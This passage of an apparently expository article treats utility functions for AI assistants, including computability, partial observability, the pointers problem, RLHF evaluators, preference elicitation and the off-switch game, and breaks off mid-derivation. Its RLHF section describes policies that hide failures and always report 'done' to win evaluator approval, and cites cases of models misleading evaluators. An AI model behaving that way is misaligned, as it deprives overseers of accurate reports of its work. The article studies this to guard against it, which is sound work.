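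Lopez-Wild's theorem concerns a program that approximates the value of one outcome or lottery, whereas Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's result concerns a program that must make a definite choice from a menu that appears one item at a time. Suppose an airline releases a new offer every day. The assistant can calculate what each offer is worth to Ana, but it cannot find out by waiting whether a better one will ever come.

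Whether a computer can evaluate a preference also depends on the form of the output. A real-valued utility can depend on every entry of an infinite sequence if later entries matter less and less, as with the discounted journeys. A choice between train and plane cannot change by small amounts, so entries beyond some point must have no effect on it.

Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also prove that every stopping rule has a single deadline by which it stops on every sequence. If a rule had no such deadline, we could pick a series of sequences on which it stops later and later. Since there are finitely many alternatives, infinitely many of these sequences share a first entry. Infinitely many of those share a second entry, and so on. Together, the shared entries form a sequence, and the rule must stop on it after some number k of entries. But some sequences in the series begin with the same k entries,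 and the rule stops later on them, which is a contradiction.

A computable rule therefore depends on a fixed number of entries, and even a machine with a small fixed memory can follow it. "Take the best of the first 20 offers" is computable, but "Wait until an offer is good enough" is computable only if the assistant also has a deadline.

### Unbounded utilities and diverging expectations

Suppose a trip has a 1/2 chance of being worth 2, a 1/4 chance of being worth 4, a 1/8 chance of being worth 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Assigning smaller probabilities to the large values can make the total finite, but de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2018) that this remedy fails for one important class of agents.

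These agents act and receive a perception in each round, and their utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. They do not know which environment they are in, and they give a positive probability to every environment that a program could simulate. Each of these probabilities has a lower bound given by a computable formula. For example, the i-th program's environment might get a probability of at least some fixed fraction of 2⁻ⁱ. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses a prior of this kind.

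De Blanc's theorem also requires the utility to be computably unbounded from above. This means that a program can use the beginning of a perception sequence to compute a guaranteed minimum utility for the whole sequence, and that these minimums have no upper limit. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

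The proof uses environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number printed by any of the first n programs that print a number. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Each of these programs has a matching environment, which runs the program and then delivers perceptions worth at least the number it prints. The probabilities of these environments have lower bounds that shrink at a computable rate, so B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of the nth bound for infinitely many n. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility. They deliver the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so this is true under every policy.

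De Blanc lists several ways to avoid undefined expected utilities. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, whose expected utility always exists. The others are to let utility depend on something other than perceptions, consider fewer environments, or use certain uncomputable utility functions.

Many agents have a bounded utility function even though no one imposed a limit. Suppose an agent's sensors have finitely many possible readings, as a digital camera does, and its utility is a computable function of all its readings. A program that computes this utility to within 1 must halt on every sequence, so by Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's result there is a fixed number k such that the program never uses more than k readings. There are finitely many sequences of k readings, so the program prints finitely many different numbers and the utility is bounded. De Blanc's result is therefore a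 problem for agents with infinitely many possible perceptions, and for agents whose utility functions are uncomputable but still allow a program to find ever higher guaranteed minimums.

### A button that may never get pushed

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes preferences that are bounded and easy to state but uncomputable. An agent can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write a history as a string of zeros with a 1 on the day of the push.

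Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. If the agent never pushes the button, the program must print a number between −11 and −9 after reading some finite number of zeros, say 500. If the agent instead first pushes the button on day 501, the program reads the same 500 zeros and prints the same number, but the correct utility is 10, so no such program can exist.

Small changes make the utility computable. With a deadline of 30 days, the program needs to read only 30 entries. Alternatively, a push on day n could be worth 20 · 0.99ⁿ − 10. The utility then approaches −10 as the push gets later, so very late pushes are almost as bad as none. Both changes alter the preferences, however, since the original agent does not mind when it pushes the button, as long as it eventually does.

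Demski acknowledges that a defender of computable utilities may be glad to exclude such preferences. One reason is that a discontinuous utility can leave an agent without a best option. For example, if a push on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pushing is worth −10, each day is a better day to push than the one before, so an agent that always waits for a better day never pushes and gets the worst result. With a continuous utility and finitely many possible events each day, there is always a best history.

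### Values for propositions

Demski argues that if such preferences are legitimate, one should give up the idea that utility is a computable function of complete descriptions of the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed the alternative, a theory that assigns both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "Ana takes the train". The theory does not require complete descriptions, so an agent may always be able to divide a proposition into more detailed ones.

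The values must fit together when the agent does so. If A and B cannot both be true and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

V(A or B) = (P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the assistant gives probability 0.2 to Ana flying and arriving on time, worth 10, and 0.2 to her flying and arriving late, worth 0. The value of her flying is (0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 5. In the standard theory, we start with the utilities of complete outcomes and derive this 5 from them. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, we can assign the 5 first, and it only has to agree with the values of the more detailed propositions according to the formula.

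For the button, the agent needs only a probability that it will ever push, which it updates as the days pass. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for pushing on day 1, 1/8 for day 2, 1/16 for day 3 and so on, leaving 1/2 for never. The value of its situation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. After n days without a push, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) that it will ever push. The value falls to about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. These updates take only simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility of a complete history. Since pushing is worth 10, the agent should push the button immediately.

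### The dispute over the argument

In a review that accompanies Demski's post, the reviewer rejects both the motivation and the solution. The reviewer doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and would prefer to understand the computable case thoroughly before generalizing. The reviewer also asks how often the expected values an agent needs are computable when the utility function is not.

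In an example from the review, a series of coin tosses selects a random computer program, and a button gets pushed on day n exactly if that program halts at step n. The probability of a push on day n is computable, because a program can read only a limited number of coin tosses in n steps, so one can try all the possibilities. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. One can run more programs for longer and add up the probabilities of those that halt, but one never knows how much is missing.

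If we call this constant Ω, the expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable. The earlier calculation was easy only because the daily probabilities formed a series with a known sum.

One could reply that the averaging formula concerns only finite divisions of a proposition. "The button gets pushed some day" divides into infinitely many days, so the formula alone does not require its probability to equal the sum of the daily probabilities. The agent could be certain that the button will get pushed eventually. This belief is computable and never contradicts the formula. But it would stay the same after a million days without a push, so the reply makes the values computable by allowing them to be badly wrong. Demski notices a similar problem in his preferred version of the theory, which uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims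 before anyone has proved or refuted them. If delay brings some benefit, such an agent may put off the push forever while believing that it will eventually push the button, and its beliefs remain coherent.

Another way to avoid the uncomputable utility is to treat "pushed some day" and "never pushed" as the only two outcomes. The utility function is then a table with the entries 10 and −10. But the agent's beliefs must still include a probability for each outcome, and in the reviewer's example that probability is uncomputable.

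Demski's example shows that an agent can sometimes calculate the values it needs even though its utility function on complete histories is uncomputable. Because the designer must check the relevant expectations for each set of beliefs, the example does not show that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory makes such calculation possible in general. In a later comment on the post, Demski concedes that he set up a false dichotomy. He also separates computability from the proposal to define utilities on propositions.

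That proposal has merits even when every utility is computable. Ana's journey has a last possible date, so her assistant has little use for preferences about an infinite future. But the assistant never has a complete description of the world, and it still has to judge how good it would be for her to take the train.

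## Valuing outcomes that are only partly observed

Ana cares whether her flight arrives on time. When her assistant books the flight, it has only a departures board and some past data. It therefore has to use the utilities of states it cannot see to assign values to its own beliefs.

### From hidden states to beliefs

In a POMDP, the model of partial observation from the first section, this takes one average. If the agent gives probability b(s) to state s, the reward it expects from action a is

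r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a)

The value of a belief adds what comes next:

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ Pr(o | a, b) · V(b′) ]

The second sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the agent's belief after it takes action a and observes o. The formula does not include the true state, so the result depends on the agent's model as much as on its utilities.

Suppose Ana values the train at 6, a punctual flight at 10 and a late one at 0, and half of all flights are late. The board shows "on time". One assistant believes that the board shows this for 90 percent of punctual flights and 30 percent of late ones. By Bayes' rule, the flight is punctual with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, so flying is worth 7.5 and the assistant books the flight. A second assistant has the same utilities but believes that the board shows "on time" for 80 percent of late flights. It calculates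 a probability of 0.53 and books the train. Someone who saw only the bookings might wrongly conclude that the second assistant values trains more.

The latest observation is often not enough. A board that has shown "on time" all morning supports a different belief from one that showed "delayed" ten minutes ago. As Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out, a reward model that reads only the current observation cannot tell such histories apart. But beliefs carry errors forward, because each one is the starting point for the next. For a certain class of POMDPs, they prove that after t steps the expected gap between the beliefs of a learned model and those of the true model is at most

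c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − p)(4 − 3q)

Here c grows with the errors in the learned model, p is the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states, and q is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations from any two states. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, then α = 0.5 and the gap is at most 2c. If p falls to 0.5, α rises to 1.25 and the theorem gives no bound, because it requires α below 1. The result suits worlds where the effects of past states fade quickly. Flight delays are not an obvious case, because an aircraft that is late in the morning tends to be late all day.

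A designer could avoid hidden states by defining utility on observations, but then the assistant would gain by tampering with the board. It would not gain if utility were defined on hidden states and its model included the tampering, because it would know that the altered board gave no information about the flight.

### The pointers problem

So far the utilities and the model have been defined over the same set of states. When an assistant serves a person, the utilities are hers and the model is the assistant's, and the two may divide up the world differently. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) observes that people's preferences are mostly about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. But the things they care about are variables in their own model of the world, and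 the pointers problem is to say what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

Suppose Ana wants to stay on the same train for her whole trip. The assistant's timetable data lists carriages and train numbers, but has no entry for "same train". The number may change at a border while she keeps her seat, or the train may divide and her carriage may separate from the part that keeps the number. The assistant can guess that she means the carriage, since she dislikes moving her luggage. But if she wants a lucky seat, nothing in the assistant's model corresponds to luck, and probably nothing in the world does either. Wentworth's example of this problem is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

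If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions inherit her mistakes, but her utility function may be undefined in the AI's own model. Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds does not help much. In Wentworth's illustration, she gives low rankings to worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, and the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. She could rank the AI's actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects herself. The AI also cannot learn her preferences from her behaviour alone, because her behaviour depends on her estimates and gives no evidence of her preferences about things she cannot affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

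One reply is that the AI should adopt her beliefs along with her utilities. If she trusts the AI's model more than her own judgement, her beliefs already support relying on it. This seems right but incomplete, because somebody still has to specify what her old concepts mean in the new model. Another reply is that language models can already interpret what people mean by "the same train". This is fair for everyday concepts, but it helps least where her concepts are confused, and a system that interprets her correctly won't necessarily act on what she means.

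Some concepts are certain to translate between agents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a hidden variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, which are independent given that variable. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers on their own. The condition is sufficient because Bob's variable must capture everything X₁ and X₂ share. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable.

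The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is of this kind, because any large part of the gas reveals it and, given the temperature, the details of distant parts are independent. Whether an airline has cancelled a flight comes close, since the board and the airline's app both reveal it. Ana's tiredness after the journey does not come close. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem still holds under small violations of its conditions, but for many pairs of observables no such variable exists, even approximately. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people often use an assistant because it predicts better than they do.

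### When an agent replaces its own model

Designers may write an agent's utility function for one model of the world, and the agent may later adopt a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent that uses a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so the agent cannot tell which states meet its goal.

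De Blanc proposes a procedure for models with finitely many hidden states, where the agent keeps the same sensors and actions:

1. Take a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over the states of the old one. Take a second map in the opposite direction.
2. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model, and also compare what the two models predict the agent will observe.
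3. Search for the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy. (The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.)
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to: U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U_old(s).

He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The search found several local optima, and he reports the best of ten runs. In that run, each end of the new corridor was matched with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell was matched with the old second and third cells with probabilities of about 0.50 each. The right end therefore keeps utility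 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

The goal in this test is a place the agent can recognize by sight. If the old third cell had been worth 1 instead, the same map would assign 1 to the new fourth cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether the agent should value the cells this way.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change. Another limit connects his method to the pointers problem. The score depends only on predictions, so it cannot separate states that differ only in value. Suppose Ana's host is either pleased to see her or merely polite, and will always behave the same way in either case. A map that matches "pleased" with "pleased" scores no better than one that swaps the two, although Ana cares which is true.

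### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a policy to score well on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. These people have the same problem as the assistant, because they too judge from observations. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an early formal treatment of the consequences.

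In their model, the evaluator sees observations O(s) of a history s and forms a belief B about what happened. She then compares histories by their expected value under that belief, using the Boltzmann choice rule. The training procedure treats her as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend on the state without any randomness, it learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

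up to a constant, where G is the true value of a history and the sum runs over the histories s′ that she considers possible. The trained policy therefore maximizes how good its behaviour looks to her.

Suppose policy A succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks and shows its failures, while policy B succeeds at 60 percent and always reports "done". A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The evaluator believes a report of "done" has a 0.9 chance of being true, so she scores A at 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and B at 0.90.

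| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Evaluator's score | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average underestimate | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The evaluator underestimates each success by 0.1 and overestimates each of B's hidden failures, which occur 40 percent of the time, by 0.9. Training on her feedback therefore favours B, the worse policy.

More scepticism would not help her, because whatever credit c above zero she gives to "done", A scores only 0.7c and B scores c. Her mistake is to give both policies' reports the same credit, when "done" from A always means success and "done" from B means success 60 percent of the time. If she knew this, she would score A at 0.7 and B at 0.6. Lang and colleagues note that the gap closes in general for an ideal Bayesian evaluator who knows the exact policy, though they call this case unrealistic.

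"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises both the evaluator's average overestimate and the score she gives. It shows overjustification if it lowers both her average underestimate and the true value. In the paper's example of overjustification, an agent installs a software package that by default reports only errors. An evaluator who doubts that the absence of output means success will reward the agent for printing long logs, even though she would rather not read them.

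By the main theorem, if the policy that scores highest under RLHF is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy scores lower, then the highest-scoring policy shows at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. This follows because a policy's score minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The highest-scoring policy has a higher score and a lower true value than the optimal one, so its average overestimate is larger, its average underestimate is smaller, or both.

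Policy B shows deceptive inflation relative to A. It also technically meets the definition of overjustification, since its underestimate is 0.06 and A's is 0.07, but its underestimate is smaller only because it has fewer successes to underestimate. The definition of overjustification is therefore broader than the name suggests.

Lang and colleagues then ask whether a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them, and find that sometimes it cannot. In the example, her feedback shows only that "done" is worth 0.9 more to her than a visible failure. This fits a success worth 1 and a hidden failure worth 0, but it also fits a success worth 0 and a hidden failure worth 9, since 0.1 × 9 is also 0.9. A learner that settled on the second reading would hide failures on purpose. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a learner that knew the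 evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback still left the values ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck.

Later work looked for conditions that remove the ambiguity. People do not hold probabilities over complete histories, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent the evaluator's belief by how strongly she thinks each of a few features is present. The value of a history is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature. Her feedback then determines the values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes in after some observation.

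Suppose an evaluator's beliefs have two features, "success" and "hidden failure", and the report "done" leads her to give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If she values the report at 0.9, a learner can't tell from that alone how much she values either outcome. But suppose she also inspects one successful task closely enough to be certain, and values it at 1. The 90% chance of success then accounts for the full 0.9, so a hidden failure must be worth 0 to her. This one inspection is enough if the learner knows her beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of her beliefs can also work if its features translate linearly into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

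The concern has also arisen in practice. Lang and Forré cite a simulated robot hand from 2017 that won approval for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They also cite work from 2024 in which language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

The learner may also have only a partial view. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that must reconstruct the hidden states before it can interpret a person's comparisons. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another, from errors in the learner's model of the world, that more comparisons do not reduce.

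### Separating a person's goals from her beliefs

An evaluator can see everything that has happened and still be wrong about what will happen next. Suppose Ana compares two unfinished journeys, one that has reached Lyon after two hours and another that has reached Dijon after three. She prefers the second because she believes a fast train leaves from Dijon, but the railway has withdrawn it. A learner that counts only the hours travelled so far would infer that Ana likes long journeys.

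Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people score such a segment by its bootstrapped return:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The rewards r express the person's goals, and V is her estimate, which may be wrong, of what will follow from the last state s_T. If each hour has a reward of −1 for Ana, and she expects five more hours from Lyon and one from Dijon, the segments score −2 − 5 = −7 and −3 − 1 = −4. The learner fits r and V together, so it can attribute her choice to a high V for Dijon. Comparisons between segments that end in the same place are especially useful, because V cancels and the difference in score depends only on the rewards.

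The theorem assumes two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are endless histories. The second is that she ranks segments by imagining how each would continue, under some fixed picture of how the world works and how the agent will behave. In that picture, the starting point must have no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. Given both axioms, some pair (r, V) represents her choices between segments, and in every such pair, r also represents her preferences over the endless histories. Her picture of the world can be entirely wrong, because it changes V but changes r only by a constant, which affects all endless histories alike.

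Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that walls stop the robot, while the other believed that it could pass through a wall and emerge on the opposite side. Both used the Boltzmann rule to choose between segments of length three. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. Multiplying V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably, and using only segments with the same final state sped it up. The simulated people followed exactly the choice model that the learner assumed, so the test shows that the method can work but not that real people choose this way.

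If people depart from that assumption by ignoring the future and counting only the rewards so far, the learner can still recover their goals by setting V to zero. But it can fail if they judge each action by how far it falls short of the one they believe is best, because a false belief about the world then becomes part of the rewards themselves.

The bootstrapped return also assumes that the person saw correctly what has already happened, and Marklund and Van Roy leave combining it with partial observation to future work. If Ana believes a false "done", she is wrong about the past, and a learner that fits r and V to her choices will still credit the hidden failure.

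## Acting while uncertain what the person wants

Even with good feedback, an assistant usually has to act before it knows exactly what its user wants. Suppose Ana's assistant has narrowed her preferences down to two hypotheses. With probability 0.6, she likes trains and values the train at 10 and the plane at 4. With probability 0.4, she dislikes trains and values the train at 0 and the plane at 8. The assistant knows everything relevant about both journeys, so it is uncertain only about Ana's preferences.

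### Expected utility, regret and the value of a question

The assistant can treat the utility function like any other unknown and average over it. The train then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the plane 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so the assistant books the train.

The assistant could also ask Ana. If she answers truthfully, she gets the train when she likes trains and the plane when she doesn't, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The question is therefore worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2, and the assistant should ask it if the time and annoyance amount to less than that. If Ana gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, the average falls to 8.52 and the value of the question to 2.52.

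An assistant that has no probabilities for what the person wants can use regret, the value lost by not choosing the best available option. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Ana likes trains (0.6) | Ana dislikes trains (0.4) | Expected utility | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Plane | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6 |

Minimax regret picks the plane. The rule suits cases where nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities, but it doesn't use probabilities even when good evidence supports them. If the assistant were 99 percent sure that Ana likes trains, the train would have an expected utility of 9.9 against 4.04 for the plane, and minimax regret would still pick the plane.

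### The scaling problem

If we double both numbers in the second hypothesis, an Ana who dislikes trains values the train at 0 and the plane at 16. Her preferences under that hypothesis stay the same, as they do under any change of scale, but the plane's expected utility rises to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.8, so the assistant now books the plane. Any multiplier above 1.125 has this effect. Minimax regret has the same weakness. If we instead halve the original numbers in the second hypothesis, the train's worst regret falls to 4 while the plane's stays at 6, and the rule switches to the train.

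Boutilier (2003) calls the average over utility functions "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how each function is represented. More data on Ana's choices would not reveal the right multiplier for a utility function, because the function predicts the same choices whichever multiplier is used, so the designer has to assume something about how the two hypotheses compare.

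For readers uneasy about averaging utilities, Boutilier (2002) suggests measuring them in money, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. If Ana would pay $60 extra for the train under the first hypothesis and $80 extra for the plane under the second, the original numbers have the right proportions. This assumes that a dollar matters equally to her under both hypotheses, which is plausible for one person with one bank balance but much less so for two travellers with different wealth.

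Another approach is to fix two points on the utility scale. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) assigns 1 to the best outcome in the decision problem and 0 to the worst for every user. This assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone.

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone should act while unsure which moral theory is true. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines six methods, each of which rescales the theories to equalize some measure of spread. With only two options, all six give Ana the train, because they make the gap between train and plane equally large under both hypotheses and the first hypothesis is more probable. With more options, the methods can recommend different ones. For example, a coach might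 also be available, worth 0 to Ana if she likes trains and 8 if she doesn't.

| Measure made equal | Size if she likes trains | Size if she dislikes trains | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 10 | 8 | Plane |
| Best minus mean | 5.33 | 2.67 | Plane |
| Mean minus worst | 4.67 | 5.33 | Train |
| Standard deviation (equivalent to variance) | 4.11 | 3.77 | Train |
| Mean distance from the median | 3.33 | 2.67 | Plane |
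| Mean difference between two options | 6.67 | 5.33 | Plane |

Adding the coach changes the choice under four of the six methods, even though the coach is never better than the plane. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, this is hard to avoid because no normalization can be independent of irrelevant alternatives if it also respects unanimous preferences and does not let one theory alone determine the result.

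The article on statistical methods judges them by a principle of "equal say", under which equally probable theories should have equal influence. Equalizing the theories' ranges of value does badly by this standard, because it gives too much influence to a theory that sorts all options into two levels. In one example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the ranges are equal, a lie is as bad under the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. The article tentatively favours equalizing variance, because this method follows from reasonable axioms under two different ways of making "equal say" precise.

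Which options go into the calculation also matters. If we rescale separately for each decision, we can get cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. The article therefore suggests rescaling once across all the decisions the agent might face instead, although it notes that this is much harder in practice.

For a single user, giving each hypothesis "equal say" seems the wrong aim. If Ana dislikes trains because she has panic attacks on them, more is at stake under that hypothesis, and giving both hypotheses the same range of utilities ignores the difference. Money or a well-chosen pair of anchors is a better way to set the scale, provided the designer checks whether a modest change of scale would change the assistant's choice. In the original example it would, which is another reason for the assistant to ask Ana.

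### Deciding what to ask

Ana's two hypotheses take one question to separate. In practice there may be a hundred outcomes and a continuous range of values for each, and finding them all would take hours. Chajewska and colleagues propose to ask only what the decision requires:

1. Start from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier users.
2. Find the best decision, using the average utility of each outcome.
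3. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, draw utility functions at random from the distribution and average how much worse this decision is than the best one for each of them.
4. If the loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the decision. Otherwise ask the question with the highest value, update the distribution on the answer, and go back to step 2.

For Ana, booking the train at once has an expected loss of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which equals the value of asking the question that resolves the uncertainty about what she wants.

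In each question, the person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The probability in the gamble determines how useful the answer is. Suppose the plane is worth 5 to Ana and the train could be worth anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. Asking whether the train is worth more than 5 raises her expected utility from 5 to 6.25. Asking whether it is worth more than 8 raises it only to 5.8. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a value where two decisions are equally good, so a program needs to consider only a limited number of questions.

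They tested the method on a decision about prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often used a single utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend testing to every woman above 35. The model had 108 outcomes, and the data were the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. Some recommendations were much worse than average, including one that lost 0.28 under the looser threshold. Most questions were far from the point where the woman would be indifferent,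 which makes them easier to answer.

The method calculates the value of each question as if it were the last, so it can stop asking too early. In Boutilier's example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she likes. Each of six risky decisions gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, and a seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

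Without any questions, a risky decision is worth 0.35 on average. If the program asks whether the sixth outcome is worth at least 0.9 and the user says yes, two pairs remain possible. The best risky decision is then worth 0.95 if it matches her pair and 0.5 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.725, which is still less than the safe decision's 0.75. If she says no, the risky decisions are worth even less. No single answer can change the decision, so a program that looks only one question ahead recommends the safe option without asking. But after a "yes", a second question would identify her pair and raise the value to 0.95. Asking one question, and a second if the first answer is "yes", is worth 0.95/3 + 0.75 × 2/3, or about 0.82, if the answers are reliable. Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question lowers the plan's value by less than 0.03 on average.

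Boutilier therefore treats the whole interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are questions and final decisions, and the observations are answers, which may be wrong with a known probability. If P is the program's current distribution over utility functions, its value is the larger of two numbers:

- the expected utility of the best decision under P
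- the largest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ · Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r)

Here c(q) is the cost of the question, the sum runs over the possible answers r, and P_r is the distribution after updating on r by Bayes' rule. The program stops when the first number is at least as large as the second, so it needs no separate threshold.

V is hard to compute because there is a continuum of utility functions and a much larger space of distributions over them. Boutilier approximated it with quadratic functions, which took hours to fit for a problem with four outcomes but then let the program choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was loose enough that the program often repeated itself or asked pointless questions.

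Other methods don't use probabilities. A program can keep the set of all utility functions that fit the answers so far, recommend the decision with the smallest worst-case regret over that set, and stop asking questions once that regret is tolerable. Wang and Boutilier compare ways of choosing questions that reduce worst-case regret quickly. For Ana, one truthful answer reduces it from 6 to 0. Brafman and colleagues built a prototype for booking flights that asks no questions about gambles. It turns the traveller's first statements into a utility function, shows her the top flights, and asks her to pick the best one. Her pick adds new constraints on the function, and the program shows a new list. Users typically found their best flight within a few rounds. Both approaches assume the answers are correct, so a single mistaken one can permanently remove the true utility function from the set.

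### Assistance games

In these interviews the user only answers questions, whereas in an assistance game she is a second player. She and the assistant have the same utility function, but only she knows it, and the assistant learns about it from what she does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes the design in three principles: the assistant's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

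Because both players want the same thing, Ana may act partly to inform the assistant. For example, she might book the first leg of a tour herself and take the train, although the plane is slightly cheaper that day, so that the assistant will book the other legs correctly. The assistant can then infer more from her choice than it could if she had been travelling alone.

These games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan over its own beliefs and also needs a model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea to a building task in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a player without being told what she wants to build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no program could store a probability for each. Their program extends AlphaZero, a method that combines tree search with a neural network, by having the network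 predict the player's actions and the rewards. It did better than both standard reinforcement learning and imitation of people, and human players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is encouraging evidence that the approach can handle large problems, but mistakes matter little when placing blocks in a game. The next game concerns cases where a mistake could be serious.

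### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study when an assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant proposes an action, then can take it immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who allows the action or switches the assistant off.

Let U be how much better the action is for the person than doing nothing. The assistant is uncertain about U, but the person knows it. Acting immediately is worth E[U], the average of U under the assistant's beliefs, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant defers, a rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0,

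E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

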